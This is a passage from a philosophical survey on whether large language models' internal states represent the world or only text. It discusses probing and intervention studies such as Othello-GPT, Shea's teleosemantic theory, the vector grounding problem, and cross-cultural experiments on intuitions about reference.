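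Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. It is an isomorphism if it also pairs states and things one to one. Mallory once required a kind of isomorphism but now says, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, that a homomorphism is enough, since two states can stand for the same thing. In a board game, for instance, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model might have a different state for each sequence. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also describes a world model as a mapping that is ideally a homomorphism.

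In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighboring places strongly excite one another. In some models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

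But correspondences are easy to find. If we line up ten pebbles from heaviest to lightest and ten cities from most to least populous, and match them in order, "heavier than" mirrors "more populous than", but the pebbles aren't about the cities. The same pebbles correspond just as well to ten rivers ordered by length.

Williams borrows another example from Shea. Suppose that the neurons in your brain differ in color. Someone could probably match them with things around you so that differences in hue mirror some relation among those things. The hues still wouldn't represent that relation, partly because nothing in your brain responds to them. So Williams also requires causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing depends on the relation between the states. He also requires the system to succeed at its tasks because its states correspond to that particular outside structure. The distances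 among states in a frog's brain might, by luck, mirror the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances among its states, this match wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

We could justify requiring causal sensitivity by the verdict that the hues represent nothing. But even someone who rejected that verdict would have to admit that the hues don't help explain what you do. Similarly, if we decided that the pebbles do represent the cities, we would have to say that they represent the rivers too, and finding a map inside a language model would no longer be a discovery.

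### Where a transformer could use a relation

Several parts of a transformer could carry content. Mallory distinguishes the content stored in the weights from the content of the activations, and suggests that some activations carry content by pointing in a certain direction. If there is a "plural" direction, an activation vector with a larger component in that direction might represent its token as plural.

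Mallory thinks that the relations between vectors can carry content too, because attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out attention, compute them. For tokens with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, a head calculates a score

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are tables of weights and the dot again stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. The score affects how much information the head moves from one token to the other. An older kind of network, which squeezes everything it has read into a single vector, has no operation that compares tokens in this way.

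One model can contain representations in several formats. Some ways of numbering tokens are arbitrary, like the numbers on football shirts, so relations among the numbers mean nothing. Relations among other states might match relations among the things they stand for, so that similar states stand for similar things. This can be useful even if nothing compares the states, because a small error in a state then leads to only a small error in what it stands for. Mallory uses the term "structural representation" only when some operation works on the relations themselves.

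### Correspondences that researchers can read

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the structure of human color vision in models trained only on text. They took the 18 most common color words from a study in which 51 people named 330 color chips. They gave each word a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance reflects how different two colors look to people. They also put the words into sentences such as "the skirt is red", ran these through BERT and two similar models, and recorded the activations.

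Researchers tested whether words for colors that look alike, as measured by distance in a color space, also have similar vectors in language models. BERT's best rank correlation was 0.26, with sentences from the web. Ignoring ties, this means that BERT's vectors and the color space put two pairs of colors in the same order of similarity about 63% of the time. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colors. They also trained a linear map from the vectors to positions in the color space. The best model scored 0.78 after they subtracted the score of a map trained on shuffled colors. But counting which words occur near each color word gave 0.72, so most of this structure is easy to find in text.

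These comparisons don't test causal sensitivity. BERT processed "violet" and "turquoise" in separate sentences, so no attention head compared their vectors. Similar vectors may still have similar effects on later layers, and a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick suggests that the arrangement of colors can affect a model's answers. As Yetman reports, they gave a model 60 examples that paired color names with numerical codes from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired names and codes at random. It did about as well (36%) when they rotated all the codes together, which made every pair unfamiliar but preserved the relations among the colors.

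Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They ran the names of places, people, works and news events through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict locations or dates from the activations. They didn't train the models themselves any further. For the largest model, the probes gave these results on names they hadn't seen:

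| Dataset | Names | R² | Usual error | Error with whole group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
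| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. The error for a name is the fraction of names that the probe puts closer to that name's right answer than it puts the name itself, so guessing would give 0.5.

The last column addresses a worry that Gurnee and Tegmark raise about their own result. Suppose the model has only a separate feature for each country. A probe could learn to turn each country's feature into the latitude and longitude of that country's center. It would then place most cities roughly right, but only the probe would contain a map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country, state or decade left out. The errors grew, especially for places, but stayed below 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and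 Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geography itself, since it might have features for larger regions as well as for countries.

A newer study, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), tested the smallest Llama-2 model on 29,503 of the same works and 17,381 of the same American places. Researchers using an ordinary probe assume that the model encodes the year itself. The new method also searches for functions of the year that a linear probe can predict well, so it can find dates arranged along a curve. The result therefore depends less on which quantity the researchers chose to look for. But a good fit still shows only that the model contains the information.

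### Correspondences that models use

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single neuron in the smallest model whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of works. They held this neuron at different values while the model continued sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". Changing the value could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses information about dates, but it doesn't show that the model uses a map of the world.

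The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip opposing discs trapped between their own. Othello-GPT was trained on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without being told the rules or shown a board. According to Yetman, up to 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. The figure was 99.98% even when the training games left out a quarter of the possible ways a game can go, so the model hadn't just memorized positions.

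Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes could classify a square as black, white or empty from the activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But they note that if the activations merely recorded the moves so far, a probe that had learned the rules could compute the board from them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that linear probes are enough, which makes this explanation less likely because a linear probe can do little computation of its own.

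Interventions are stronger evidence. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a different color for one square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game. The model's legal moves therefore seem to depend on a correspondence between its states and the board, as Williams requires. If those states are about the board, the altered ones are also wrong about the actual game.

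Later work found that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by combining many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than by following one consistent procedure. Millière and Buckner call this a "bag of heuristics". Othello-GPT still meets the conditions on information and use, because a system can use information about a square that it has pieced together from rules of thumb. But if we also required a globally coherent model of the game, Othello-GPT wouldn't qualify. The reason for requiring coherence would be explanatory and wouldn't depend on a thought experiment, since a system with conflicting rules is more likely to fail in unusual positions.

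Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied an ordinary language model, GPT2-Medium. They asked it for the capital of Poland after an example about France, and at each layer they checked which word it would produce if it stopped there. At layer 18, the word was "Poland". In layer 19, part of the network added a vector o to the current vector x, and the word became "Warsaw":

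x_Poland + o ≈ x_Warsaw

They then added the same vector while the model processed nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated several times, with nothing to indicate that the answer should be a capital. "Beijing" became the model's top candidate. Across 248 countries and territories, the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third among the model's candidates and came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A similar vector for capitalizing words worked much better and had no effect in only 4% of cases.

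Williams takes this as a hint of causal sensitivity. The step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for many countries, and the model's output depends on that step, but this doesn't show that the model is sensitive to distances between vectors in general. The failures are also hard to interpret. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between some less familiar countries and their capitals, and the way it splits names into tokens also caused errors. The model would fail if we required the same step to work for every country, but a partial correspondence is enough if we only want to explain the answers it gets right in this way. Harding similarly says that how much evidence we should ask for depends on what we want to explain.

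All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may work differently. Researchers have since traced longer chains of states inside a larger, commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, two papers from 2025 showed that the model activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line that ends with one. They also showed that a concept activates the same features in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the network then express it in each language. These studies add evidence about how states work together, which a test of one state at a time can't provide.

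Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which a transformer learned to follow chains of assignments in simple computer programs, where one variable gets its value from another. Early in training, the transformer relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a general method, in which attention heads moved information between tokens in the same way whatever the variables and values were. This is the kind of operation on relations that Mallory asks for, though the model was trained on an artificial task.

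Researchers have also built "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Goldstein and Levinstein think oracles partly answer the worry that probes find information a model doesn't use, because nobody trains an oracle to look for one particular feature. But an oracle can work out far more than a linear probe can, so there is even more reason to worry that it works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers would still need to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

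### Testing models against every theory

Philosophers disagree about which theory of representation is right, so Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against conditions from all the leading ones. They conclude that there is strong evidence for each:

| Condition | Example of the evidence | System |
|---|---|---|
| States carry information about the world | Probes can read the board | Othello-GPT |
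| States cause behavior | Changing a square changes the predicted moves | Othello-GPT |
| States support familiar patterns of reasoning | Like people, it judges whether something is a mop more by its shape and use than by why someone made it | GPT-4 |
| States mirror the structure of what they represent | It can extend a few examples of colors or directions to new ones | GPT-3 |
| States result from selection | Training keeps weights that predict well | Language models in general |

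This strategy lets someone accept that models represent things without choosing a theory. Suppose, for illustration, that you are 70% confident that one of these theories is right, and 90% confident that models satisfy whichever one is right. You should then be at least 63% confident that models represent things.

The argument works only if a theory treats its condition as sufficient for representation, and many of these conditions are only necessary. Theorists who appeal to structure, for example, rarely think that a correspondence is enough, for the reasons the pebbles illustrate. The evidence also comes from different systems. If a theory requires one state to carry information, cause behavior and mirror the world, it isn't enough that a state in a board-game model does the first two and a state in a chatbot does the third. Othello-GPT comes closest to doing all three, but only for a board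 game.

Agreement among these theories is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently. Philosophers have revised them for decades to fit the same judgments about frogs, maps and mistaken identifications of horses, so an error in those judgments could have affected all of them. And Goldstein and Levinstein deliberately set aside theories that say representation depends on conscious experience or can't be explained in physical terms.

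The selection condition depends most on verdicts about imagined cases. Someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts will drop it, and someone who agrees with Millikan that he doesn't will keep it. The choice doesn't change any results from probes or interventions, but it may affect what the states are about. In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, so a state that carries information about one carries information about the other. A theorist who looks at structure might say the state is about the board, because its parts are related as the squares are, while one who looks at selection might say it is only about the next move in the list, because that is all the model learned to predict.

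## Are a language model's internal states about the world or about text?

People can agree on every experiment with Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether its states are about the board or only about the next move in the list. The same disagreement arises over chatbots. Some state inside a chatbot helps it complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The state correlates with both a fact about Poland and the fact that people usually write "Warsaw" after those words, because people are usually right about capitals. A theory of content has to explain which of these correlations, if either, determines what the state is about.

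Much of the debate relies on Shea's theory, which starts from the tasks that a system performs.

### From tasks to contents

Shea's definitions are roughly these:

1. An output is a **robust outcome function** of a system if the system produces it in response to different inputs, and under different outside conditions that could affect whether it succeeds.
2. An output is a **stabilized function** if producing it in the past systematically helped to keep the system producing it. It may have helped the system's ancestors to survive and reproduce, the system may have learned from the results, or, if the system is an organism, the output may have kept it alive.
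3. An output is a **task function** if it is a robust outcome function and is also either a stabilized function or something that a person designed the system to do.
4. An internal state **represents** a condition if it correlates with that condition, and this correlation directly explains how the system's internal processing performs its task functions.

Shea illustrates robust outcomes and stabilized functions with an imaginary machine that moves back and forth along a workbench. Wherever it starts, and even if someone pushes it off course, it ends up at the same spot, so reaching that spot is a robust outcome. At first, the machine's target changes at random from time to time. Eventually the machine happens to stop at a charging point, and recharging fixes the target there. Reaching the charger is now a stabilized function too, because having recharged there before helps explain why the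 machine goes there now.

Shea deliberately keeps the list of stabilizing processes short. A leaky gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it. The leaking then helps explain why the hose still leaks, but Shea doesn't want to count leaking as the hose's task.

One part of the machine, r, changes with the machine's position on the bench. Suppose a lamp at one end lights the bench, so r also correlates with brightness. We can explain how the machine finds the charger by mentioning position alone. If we mentioned brightness instead, we would have to add that brightness varies with position. So r represents position. Shea uses the same test to decide that the frog's state represents nutritious flying objects.

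Shea then imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a similar machine by chance. It goes to one spot on the bench until another accident resets it, and then it goes to a different spot. Shea thinks nothing settles at first whether the machine is now making a mistake or has a new task. Once it has recharged at the original spot, however, ending up somewhere else is a failure.

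If we judged that the machine could fail before it had any history, success and failure wouldn't depend on history, and a model's training might not matter to what its states are about. Shea admits that the example alone provides only "an argument from intuition", which he considers inadequate. He adds that a history of successful recharging explains why the machine goes to the charger and has parts suited to getting there. The machine that has just formed by accident has no such history to explain its behavior or its parts.

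### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams applies this approach to a language model that can name capitals. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

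What the state behind the answer "Warsaw" represents can depend on the same choice of task. Suppose the model's task is to name capitals. The state's correlation with the actual capital then directly explains the model's past successes, whereas its correlation with what people write explains them only if we add that people usually write the right city. So the state represents Warsaw as the capital, and it became incorrect when the capital moved. If the task is to predict text, the correlation with what people write directly explains the successes, and the state correctly represents "Warsaw" as the likely next word. Fine-tuning adds a third possible task, which is to give answers that human raters accept.

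| The model's task | What the state represents | The state after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Predict text | "Warsaw" is the likely next word | Correct |
| Give answers that raters accept | Raters believe that Warsaw is the capital | Correct until the raters hear the news |
| Name capitals | Warsaw is the capital | Incorrect |

Most people would say the model's answer is wrong. This judgment is about the model's words, so it doesn't show which row of the table is right. If those words inherit their reference from people's writing, the answer can be false even though the state that produced it is correct about text.

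A system's task doesn't always determine what its internal states represent either. Williams points out that a model whose task is to predict text might still represent actual capitals as a step toward its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right capital and then change the answer. Similarly, the machine on the workbench has the task of reaching a charger, but one of its parts represents the machine's position.

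Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model relies on its internal states' correspondence to the world or to text. It would use countries that are often mentioned with a city other than their capital, such as Australia with Sydney or Nigeria with Lagos. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the patterns in text. They would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance. But they would first have to decide what counts as an improvement. Williams thinks it means predicting likely text better for a model with only pre-training, and giving more true answers for a model fine-tuned on human feedback.

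As Williams reports, Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They changed the activations of two models so that a probe placed cities farther from their true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the countries those cities were in. This suggests that the models used the spatial information. However, both models had only been pre-trained, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not how accurate they were. They also didn't test the effect of changing the correspondence with patterns in text.

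Egan would probably say that theorists choose the model's task, and so its contents, to suit their own interests. Williams thinks the way developers trained the model can settle what its task is.

### What each stage of training rewards

In pre-training, a model's score depends only on how well it predicts text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of documents containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 15% with "Sydney". If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" a probability of 1 − p, its average loss is

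−0.85 ln p − 0.15 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.42, when p is 0.85. A model that was 99% confident in "Canberra" would have a loss of about 0.70. Training would therefore push the model toward giving "Sydney" a 15% chance, even though Sydney certainly isn't the capital, because truth affects the loss only by affecting what people write.

Fine-tuning on human feedback instead rewards answers raters prefer. Williams argues that if raters prefer answers because they are true, then truth is part of why the model came to produce such answers. In Shea's terms, giving true answers becomes a stabilized function.

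Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that developers train models to predict tokens at every stage of training. They say that any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations among tokens. Their view fits the part of fine-tuning in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. It fits less well when developers reward whole answers, because those rewards need not depend on whether the answer matches any existing text.

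Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that language models directly represent the world. Ruyant asks what they represent in the way that scientific models do, and answers that it is a class of appropriate writing that their makers construct. But a scientific model can represent an epidemic because people use it that way, even if none of its parts has original content. So Ruyant could be right about what a language model as a whole represents without settling what its internal states are about.

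### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of a model's states are about the world even if the model has learned only from text. The problem in their title is a new version of one the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who knew no Chinese could go from symbol to symbol forever without learning what any of them stands for. Older AI systems, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, seemed to be in the same position. Language models manipulate vectors instead, but it is equally unclear how relations among vectors could connect any of them to the world.

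Connecting words to pictures, to other words or to a database only links one representation to another. It doesn't link a representation to what it is about, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call "referential grounding". For that, they require that a state carry information about something in the world and that evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

They think language models can easily meet the condition on information, because the world affects what people write, and what people write affects the models. This connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. If an indirect connection weren't enough, people couldn't think about much of what they learn from books. The uranium example is less helpful for a system whose every connection to the world is indirect, since people who have never seen uranium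 have seen other metals.

The condition on selection is harder to meet. A model's most immediate function is to predict the next token, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can also have more distant functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. They imagine raters who always prefer the answer with more true statements and fewer false ones, and developers who use these preferences to adjust the model's weights. Internal states that carry information about the world would then persist because they help the model give true answers. Their function would be to track the facts, and they would misrepresent the facts when they failed to do so. A model that sometimes invents things can still have such states, just as a heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

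Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, such a minor stage of training, could decide whether a model's states are about anything, since it is not what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that unimpressive systems, such as many simple animals, can have states with content, and that an impressive system might have none. This answers the point about impressiveness, but a related worry remains.

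Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the worry in a case called Lucky Pre-Training. One model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned. Another is only pre-trained, but by an extraordinary coincidence it ends up with exactly the same weights. They accept that some of the fine-tuned model's states would have content that the same states in the lucky model would lack. Perhaps the fine-tuned model's state for Warsaw would be about the city and the lucky model's would not, although both models would answer every question the same way.

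This case is harder for them than an accidental copy with no history, because both models learned from text that people wrote about Warsaw. Anyone certain that identical models must have the same contents has to reject the argument from fine-tuning. On the evidence reading, that judgment counts against the argument, but the reasons for tying content to selection might outweigh it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorizing descriptions. In the Canberra example, a model that could tell from the rest of a document whether the author knew the capital could reduce its loss below 0.42. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT. They think training selected the states that track the board because those states helped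 the model predict legal moves.

They suggest that functions might even arise while a model is reading a prompt. Given a few examples of a task, the model may in effect infer the task and favor activations that suit it. If the task is to match color names with color codes, success depends on facts about color. The model's states could then acquire new functions without any change to its weights, though it is unclear whether such brief processing counts as selection.

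The argument from pre-training seems stronger for board games than for capital cities. Othello-GPT learned from lists containing only legal moves, and the board determines which moves are legal, so a state that tracks the board directly explains the model's successful predictions. What people write about Poland depends on what they believe about it, so a state that tracks the actual capital explains successful predictions only if we add that most writers know the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to yield content about the world only in limited domains.

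### Facts or what people believe?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, uses the same family of theories to argue instead that language models have serious trouble meeting the condition on selection. On this view, pre-trained states represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects the states toward human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers.

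Fine-tuning may seem to lead only to human beliefs, because raters can reward only what they take to be true. When the raters are wrong, training favors their beliefs over the facts. If Poland had moved its capital before fine-tuning and the raters hadn't heard, they would still have rewarded "Warsaw". Suppose the raters are wrong about 5 of 100 questions. A model that always gave the true answer would be rewarded 95 times, while a model that always gave the answer the raters believed would be rewarded all 100 times.

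Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' isolated mistakes matter less than shared ones. If one rater misreads a question and another confuses two cities, a model can't learn to predict these slips, so its best strategy is still to give the true answer. Shea also requires an output to be systematically rewarded before it has a stabilized function, so a few accidental rewards for false answers wouldn't count. But raters may share a mistake, such as a popular myth, and a model can learn to repeat it. A state might therefore be about the facts on topics that raters know well and about popular opinion on others.

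This reply helps less if we describe the model's task as earning rewards. Even when the raters are right, the facts affect the reward only through what the raters believe. Shea's test would then favor the view that the model's internal states represent the raters' beliefs.

Suppose a trainer hides samples of explosive and gives a dog a treat when it sits where the trainer believes a sample is. Most people would still say that the dog's state is about the explosive, or at least about its smell, and not about the trainer's beliefs. If so, someone's belief can determine the reward without being what the trained state represents. If the state were about the trainer's beliefs, it would be hard to explain how any animal could learn about the world from a trainer. This verdict on the dog shows that the objection isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that language models are like the dog. The dog can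 smell the explosive for itself, whereas everything that a text-only model receives about Poland comes through what people have written.

*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a related objection. A frog that snaps at a shadow goes hungry whether or not anyone notices, and cases like this made teleosemantics plausible. A false answer has no consequences for a language model unless a rater marks it down, so Cojocariu thinks the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters. Cojocariu also holds that grounding requires an organism's own encounters with things, but someone can accept the objection about raters without accepting this.

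Even if fine-tuning yields only states about human beliefs, those states aren't just about text. What people believe about Poland is a fact about people, and they can believe it without writing it down. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can understand things in ways that are relevant to the world without having states that are about the world. If that is right, a model whose states are only about human beliefs might still understand something.

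### Answers that don't depend on a rater

The objection about raters is weaker when developers reward answers that a program can check. For example, developers can run the code a model writes and base the reward on whether it passes a set of tests, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Training might then select a state because it tracks a fact about the running code, such as whether a list is empty at a certain point.

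People still write the tests, and code that passes a bad test earns the same reward as code that works, so the model's task might be to pass tests rather than to write working code. But whether code passes a test depends on what happens when a computer runs it, not on what anyone believes. If the program only compares an answer to a math problem with one that a person wrote down, the reward again depends on what that person believed, though the person is probably right. Rewards for good code also give us no obvious reason to think the model's states about capitals have changed.

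Giving a language model a robotic body doesn't necessarily help make its internal states about the world either. In a system called SayCan, a language model turns an instruction into a series of simple steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. They also think that adding pictures isn't enough. A model called CLIP learned to match images with captions, and they doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything beyond what matching requires.

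In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with data about a robot's body and movements. They think training selects some of these systems' internal states because those states help produce effects in the world. If the reward depends on whether a robot picks up a cup, a robot that gets the cup's position wrong will fail no matter what anyone believes, much like the frog that snaps at a shadow. But if the robot learns by copying recorded movements, its score depends on how well it matches the recording. We can then ask whether its states are about the cup or about what the person in the recording did, just as we asked whether a chatbot's states are about Warsaw or about what people write.

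Connecting a model to outside tools can also help it correct mistakes without changing what its states are about. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that having content is different from being able to detect and repair a new error. If Poland moved its capital, a model might have a state that is about the capital but wrong, and have no way to find out. With a search engine, it could read about the move and give the right answer. If content depends on training, the search engine wouldn't change what the original state was about.

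Reynolds predicts that each source of correction will help mainly with the tasks it suits. Running code should help a model fix its programs, while human ratings should make its answers fit the conversation better before making them more responsive to the facts. Researchers could test these predictions without agreeing on a theory of content or on a verdict about any imagined case.

### Do theories built for animals apply?

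In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 talk, Coelho Mollo describes three options:

- Our best theories of representation apply to current AI systems as they stand.
- They apply, but only with important changes.
- AI systems need a substantially different theory.

Coelho Mollo doubts that existing theories apply as they stand. Most AI systems that researchers study in this way are software without a body, and they learn from text and photos people produced, so they lack direct causal relations with the world. They also haven't gone through natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training counts as the kind of learning that can give states a function.

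These problems are more serious for some theories than for others. Shea's definitions allow an output to become a stabilized function through learning, and they don't restrict learning to animals. Someone who accepts that adjusting a model's weights is learning could therefore apply the definitions with few changes. Shea also allows for functions that come from design, and developers design chatbots to give true answers. But he sets such functions aside when he explains original content, because they depend on what the designers think.

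Coelho Mollo finds it more plausible that existing theories apply with changes. Defenders of these theories would have to show that indirect relations to the world are enough, and that training selects states because of facts about the world, not only because of how people represent those facts. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises this last difficulty, and Coelho Mollo treats it as unresolved. If nobody can resolve it, the states of AI systems would represent only how certain groups of people represent things.

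A new theory of content would avoid forcing AI systems into categories that philosophers made for animals. But if it also explained content by information and selection, it might be a modified version of the old theories. If it explained content in a completely different way, researchers might lose their justification for studying AI systems with methods from cognitive science. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good theory should still distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles of content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those vehicles. They also want to leave room for contents that don't match any human concept.

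Verdicts about imagined cases could help with this choice, because such cases can separate the features that theories mention, which usually occur together in animals. A frog has ancestors, a body and direct contact with flies, so studying ordinary frogs won't show which of these its states need in order to be about anything. Swampman has a body but no ancestors, and the two models in Lucky Pre-Training have the same weights but different training. On the constraint reading, a verdict on such a case could rule out a theory for both animals and AI systems. On the evidence reading, the theory might still be our best account of frogs, and we would have to ask separately how much we can learn about language models from its success with frogs.

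The philosopher Rosa Cao looks for a theory of content that doesn't depend on history, both because many people judge that Swampman has thoughts and because psychologists and neuroscientists freely posit representations without mentioning evolutionary history. Cao therefore tries to define functions without appealing to past selection. The argument from scientific practice would still hold even if everyone decided that Swampman has no thoughts. If content didn't depend on history, we wouldn't need to say that the two models in Lucky Pre-Training have different contents.

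Shea would rely on explanations rather than verdicts about cases. In a reply to critics, Shea says that deciding which outputs count as successes is a job for theorists who study how scientists explain behavior, and that they may have to reclassify some cases. Theorists could approach language models the same way, by looking for situations in which text, belief and fact differ. Suppose a model reads an official notice that Poland's capital is now Kraków, along with a survey in which most people still say Warsaw. If it answers "Kraków" when asked for the capital and "Warsaw" when asked what most people think, it must be distinguishing the capital from popular opinion about it. That would be hard to explain if its states tracked only popular opinion. But someone who thinks its states are about text could still say that each answer is simply the likely continuation of what the model has just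 read.

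## How far verdicts about imagined cases can be trusted

Philosophers often say what verdict most people would reach about a case without asking them. For *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) surveyed 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Both groups read, in English, Kripke's story in which Gödel claims credit for a theorem that Schmidt proved.

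In their version, a man called John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the proof or the person who took the credit. The first answer fits the description theory, and the second is Kripke's. Each student also read a similar story with a Chinese name, so they could agree with Kripke up to twice. On average, the Western students agreed with him 1.13 times (about 57% of their answers) and the Chinese students 0.63 times (about 32%).

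Machery and colleagues had predicted this difference. Earlier research suggested that Westerners pay more attention to causes when they classify things, which fits Kripke's theory, and that East Asians pay more attention to similarity, which fits the description theory. The experiment didn't test whether these habits explain the difference. I find it more worrying for philosophers that the Western students were nearly evenly split, since almost all philosophers, including most of Kripke's opponents, share his verdict.

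Researchers have since pooled 13 studies of this kind, with 4,691 participants. In response to the original form of the Gödel story, 55% of Westerners' answers and 36% of East Asians' answers agreed with Kripke. The results varied a lot between studies for unexplained reasons, and at least one replication didn't find the difference. But *What is in a name* (2019) reports that American and Chinese children already differ at age seven, so later education can't be the cause.

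Chinese and English speakers seem to differ about the Gödel story in particular. In five recent online studies with more than 2,000 speakers of Mandarin, the two groups again differed about that story, but they did not consistently differ about Twin Earth. This is somewhat reassuring for externalists. However, people gave similar answers when the stories were about made-up words for tools and games, so their answers may not reveal anything special about names or about words like "water".

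Other verdicts have been more consistent. The *Registered replication report* on cases like that of Smith and the inherited Ford covers 4,724 people in 19 regions and found evidence that people are reluctant to call a belief knowledge when it is true only by luck. So we can't infer from the Gödel results whether people will agree about Swampman or the Chinese Room.

### Who or what is the question about?

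Suppose you see a woman leaving a party, mistake her for Ana and say, "Ana is leaving early." In one sense you are talking about the woman you saw, but the name "Ana" still refers to Ana. Critics of the Gödel experiment point out that "Who is John talking about?" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean "Who does John have in mind?" or "Who does the name he uses refer to?"

Sytsma and Livengood argued in 2011 that the question is also ambiguous. Readers might answer from the point of view of John, who thinks he is talking about whoever proved the theorem, or of the narrator, who knows about the theft. When researchers asked readers whom they themselves would take John to be talking about, more people in both groups agreed with Kripke. A later study still found a cultural difference after removing this ambiguity.

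Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues (2018) also object, in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation*, that some of the translated answers were ambiguous because Japanese and Chinese have no word that works quite like "the". When they controlled for this in two experiments, the results suggested that Japanese speakers may not differ from English speakers. Ambiguity from translation can't explain the original result, though, because the students in Hong Kong read the story in English.

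The first ambiguity matters most for language models. Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between what a word refers to and what an agent refers to is much the same as the one in Ana's case. If the students were saying whom John had in mind, their answers don't bear directly on whether the name "Peano" in a chatbot's output refers to Peano. Those answers would then have little effect on the argument that models inherit reference, whether the students disagreed with one another or all agreed with Kripke.

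Mallon, Machery and colleagues think the disagreement is real. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, they say philosophers should therefore stop deriving important conclusions from theories of reference, because a theory that allowed for such varied verdicts could no longer support them. Their objection seems to apply to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about language models, which moves from a theory of reference to the conclusion that a model's words can refer. If names work differently for different people, then "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in a chatbot's answer might be a false claim about Peano for one reader and a true one about Gödel for another.

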